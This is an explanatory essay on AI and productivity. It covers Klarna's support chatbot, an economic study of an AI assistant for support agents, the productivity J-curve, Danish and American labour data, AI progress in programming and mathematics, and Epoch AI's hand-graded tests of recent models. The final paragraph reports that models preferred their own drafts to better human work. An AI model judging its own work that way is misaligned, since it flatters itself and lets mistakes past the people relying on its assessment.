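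These figures imply about 3,300 chats a month for each of the 700 agents, or 20 an hour. Nobody could work through 20 difficult problems in an hour, so most of the chats must have been simple. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tested the assistant in 2024 and called it "a filter to get to customer support". He found that it recited Klarna's help pages accurately and quickly passed him to a person.

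Klarna's public claims about AI went further than the evidence. In December 2024 the company said it had hired nobody for a year, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. In May he told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a human.

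The retreat from AI that newspapers reported at Klarna was small. Ivanova found that the company had taken on two freelance agents in a trial and was still not replacing employees who left. According to CX Dive, one aim of the trial was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers who answered Klarna's customers. The chatbot's share of the work kept growing, and CXM (2025) reported in November that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million.

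The chatbot therefore worked well for simple questions but still needed people behind it. An average satisfaction score could have hidden its weakness on hard questions. If nine in ten customers have easy questions and rate the chatbot 4.5 out of 5, while the tenth has a hard one and rates it 2, the average is 4.25, which beats a human team that scores 4.2 on both kinds. All the savings figures are Klarna's own estimates, with no comparison group. Klarna also had a reason to advertise AI savings, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025.

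### An assistant for 5,172 support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides better evidence on customer service. It found that an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15 percent on average. The agents gave technical support by chat for a business software company. The assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually from 2020, so the economists could use company records to compare agents who had it with others who did not have it yet.

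With the AI assistant, the least skilled customer support agents resolved about a third more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to beginners, because the company had trained it to favour the kinds of replies those agents gave. When the software went down for a while, agents who had been using it kept part of their gain, which suggests they had learned from it.

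Checking took little extra effort here because an agent has to read a reply before sending it. Customers also told the agent within minutes if the advice had not worked. Few office jobs have both features. The study covers one company and one kind of work and was not a randomised trial, but it measured the gain in ordinary use over months, with a model far weaker than those of 2026.

### The productivity J-curve

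A gain like this has little effect on a whole company's results. If support agents are 5 percent of the staff, making them 15 percent more productive adds about 0.75 percent to the company's output per worker. Reorganising the rest of the company around AI takes time and money. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a useful technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises.

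Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but they mostly record spending on retraining staff and redesigning jobs as a cost that creates no asset. Measured productivity is output sold divided by labour, or Y/L, which leaves out the value of the reorganisation. If I is that value, a fuller measure would be (Y + I)/L.

Suppose 100 workers each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around a new technology, which raises the output of the other 90 by 5 percent in the second year. In the third year all 100 make goods, and each produces 15 percent more than at the start.

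| Year | Output sold | Value of reorganisation | Measured change since start | Change with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 million | 0 | | |
| 1 | $9.00 million | $1 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.45 million | $1 million | −5.5% | +4.5% |
| 3 | $11.50 million | 0 | +15% | +15% |

The statistics understate progress in the first two years and overstate it in the third, when measured productivity rises 22 percent and the fuller measure rises 10 percent. Over time, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

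Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computers and software had been counted. They inferred the size of that investment largely from share prices, reasoning that investors value a company's computers far above their cost only if the company has also built skills and procedures around them. If investors were overpaying for technology companies, the estimate is too high.

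Kristina McElheran and three colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that factories that adopted AI before chatbots arrived tended to lose productivity at first, and that earlier adopters did better later. The most famous example of such a delay is still the dynamo, whose gains came only after factories were rebuilt.

### Danish pay and American productivity

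*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. A later version ruled out effects above about 2 percent two years after chatbots arrived.

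Survey results for American businesses are similar. Tabarrok reports that in a Census supplement from the winter of 2025 to 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had raised their total employment over six months, 2.0 percent said AI had lowered it, and 95.7 percent saw no change.

These results are compatible with the J-curve, which predicts little visible benefit at this stage, but they would look the same if chatbots were nearly useless to employers. Pay is also an indirect test, since the employer may keep the whole gain or the worker may take it as an easier day. The Danish survey shows that reorganisation had started. Many employers were training staff or building their own chatbots, and about 8 percent of workers had new tasks because of AI, including some who did not use it themselves.

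American productivity has neither dipped nor surged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947.

A rough calculation shows how much AI might have added to productivity. In the Census Bureau's survey of workers, 31 percent of those who had used AI in the past week said it saved them one to two hours, and a quarter said it saved less than an hour. If half of all workers saved two hours of a 40-hour week, that would be 2.5 percent of all working time, or about 0.8 percent a year if it built up over three years. If all of that time had become extra output, other sources of productivity growth would have contributed only about 1.3 percent a year, which is weak by recent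 standards. More likely, the savings were often smaller than people thought, or the time went into things that GDP does not count. The statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because annual productivity growth often moves by a percentage point for unrelated reasons.

Supporters of the J-curve need to say how long the dip in productivity can last, or no result could count against the theory. A fair test would compare firms that retrained staff and redesigned work around AI by 2024 with similar firms that did not. If the first group's measured output per hour is no higher by about 2029, after its spending on reorganisation has levelled off, the theory is wrong about generative AI. For the whole economy, the theory would look doubtful if most firms had used AI regularly for several years and productivity was still growing at its old rate. About a quarter of American firms use AI at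 all, so 2026 is too early for that test. An immediate surge in productivity would not confirm the theory, since it would mean little reorganisation was necessary.

### Where forecasts were too low

In software and mathematics, AI improved faster than many careful forecasters expected. In March 2025, METR published a measure of the longest programming tasks that AI could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best model could then manage tasks of about an hour, and that length had been doubling every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend to February 2026 gave about three hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was more than ten, with a wide margin of error. Customers noticed the improvement, which helps explain Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

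Forecasters were further off in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasters with the best records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had already published, and the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified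 the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. People who dismissed the October 2025 claim were right, but they could infer little from it about the next year's results.

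The formula for a pilot's net gain shows the advantage of programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check. A program can run thousands of tests on new code. The day after OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Developers can also use such checks to train the models. To get the same gains elsewhere, companies need a way of finding mistakes that takes less effort than doing the work.

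### Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and analysis that had no automatic check. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this large difference. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

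One organisation set the tasks, the standard and the grades, so the result may not carry over to other offices. A draft that falls short of an employee's standard can still save time. If an analyst needs ten hours to write a report but only four to bring a model's draft up to standard, she saves six hours. But the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that asked a model to judge its own drafts instead would save the analyst's remaining four hours but let more of the mistakes through.
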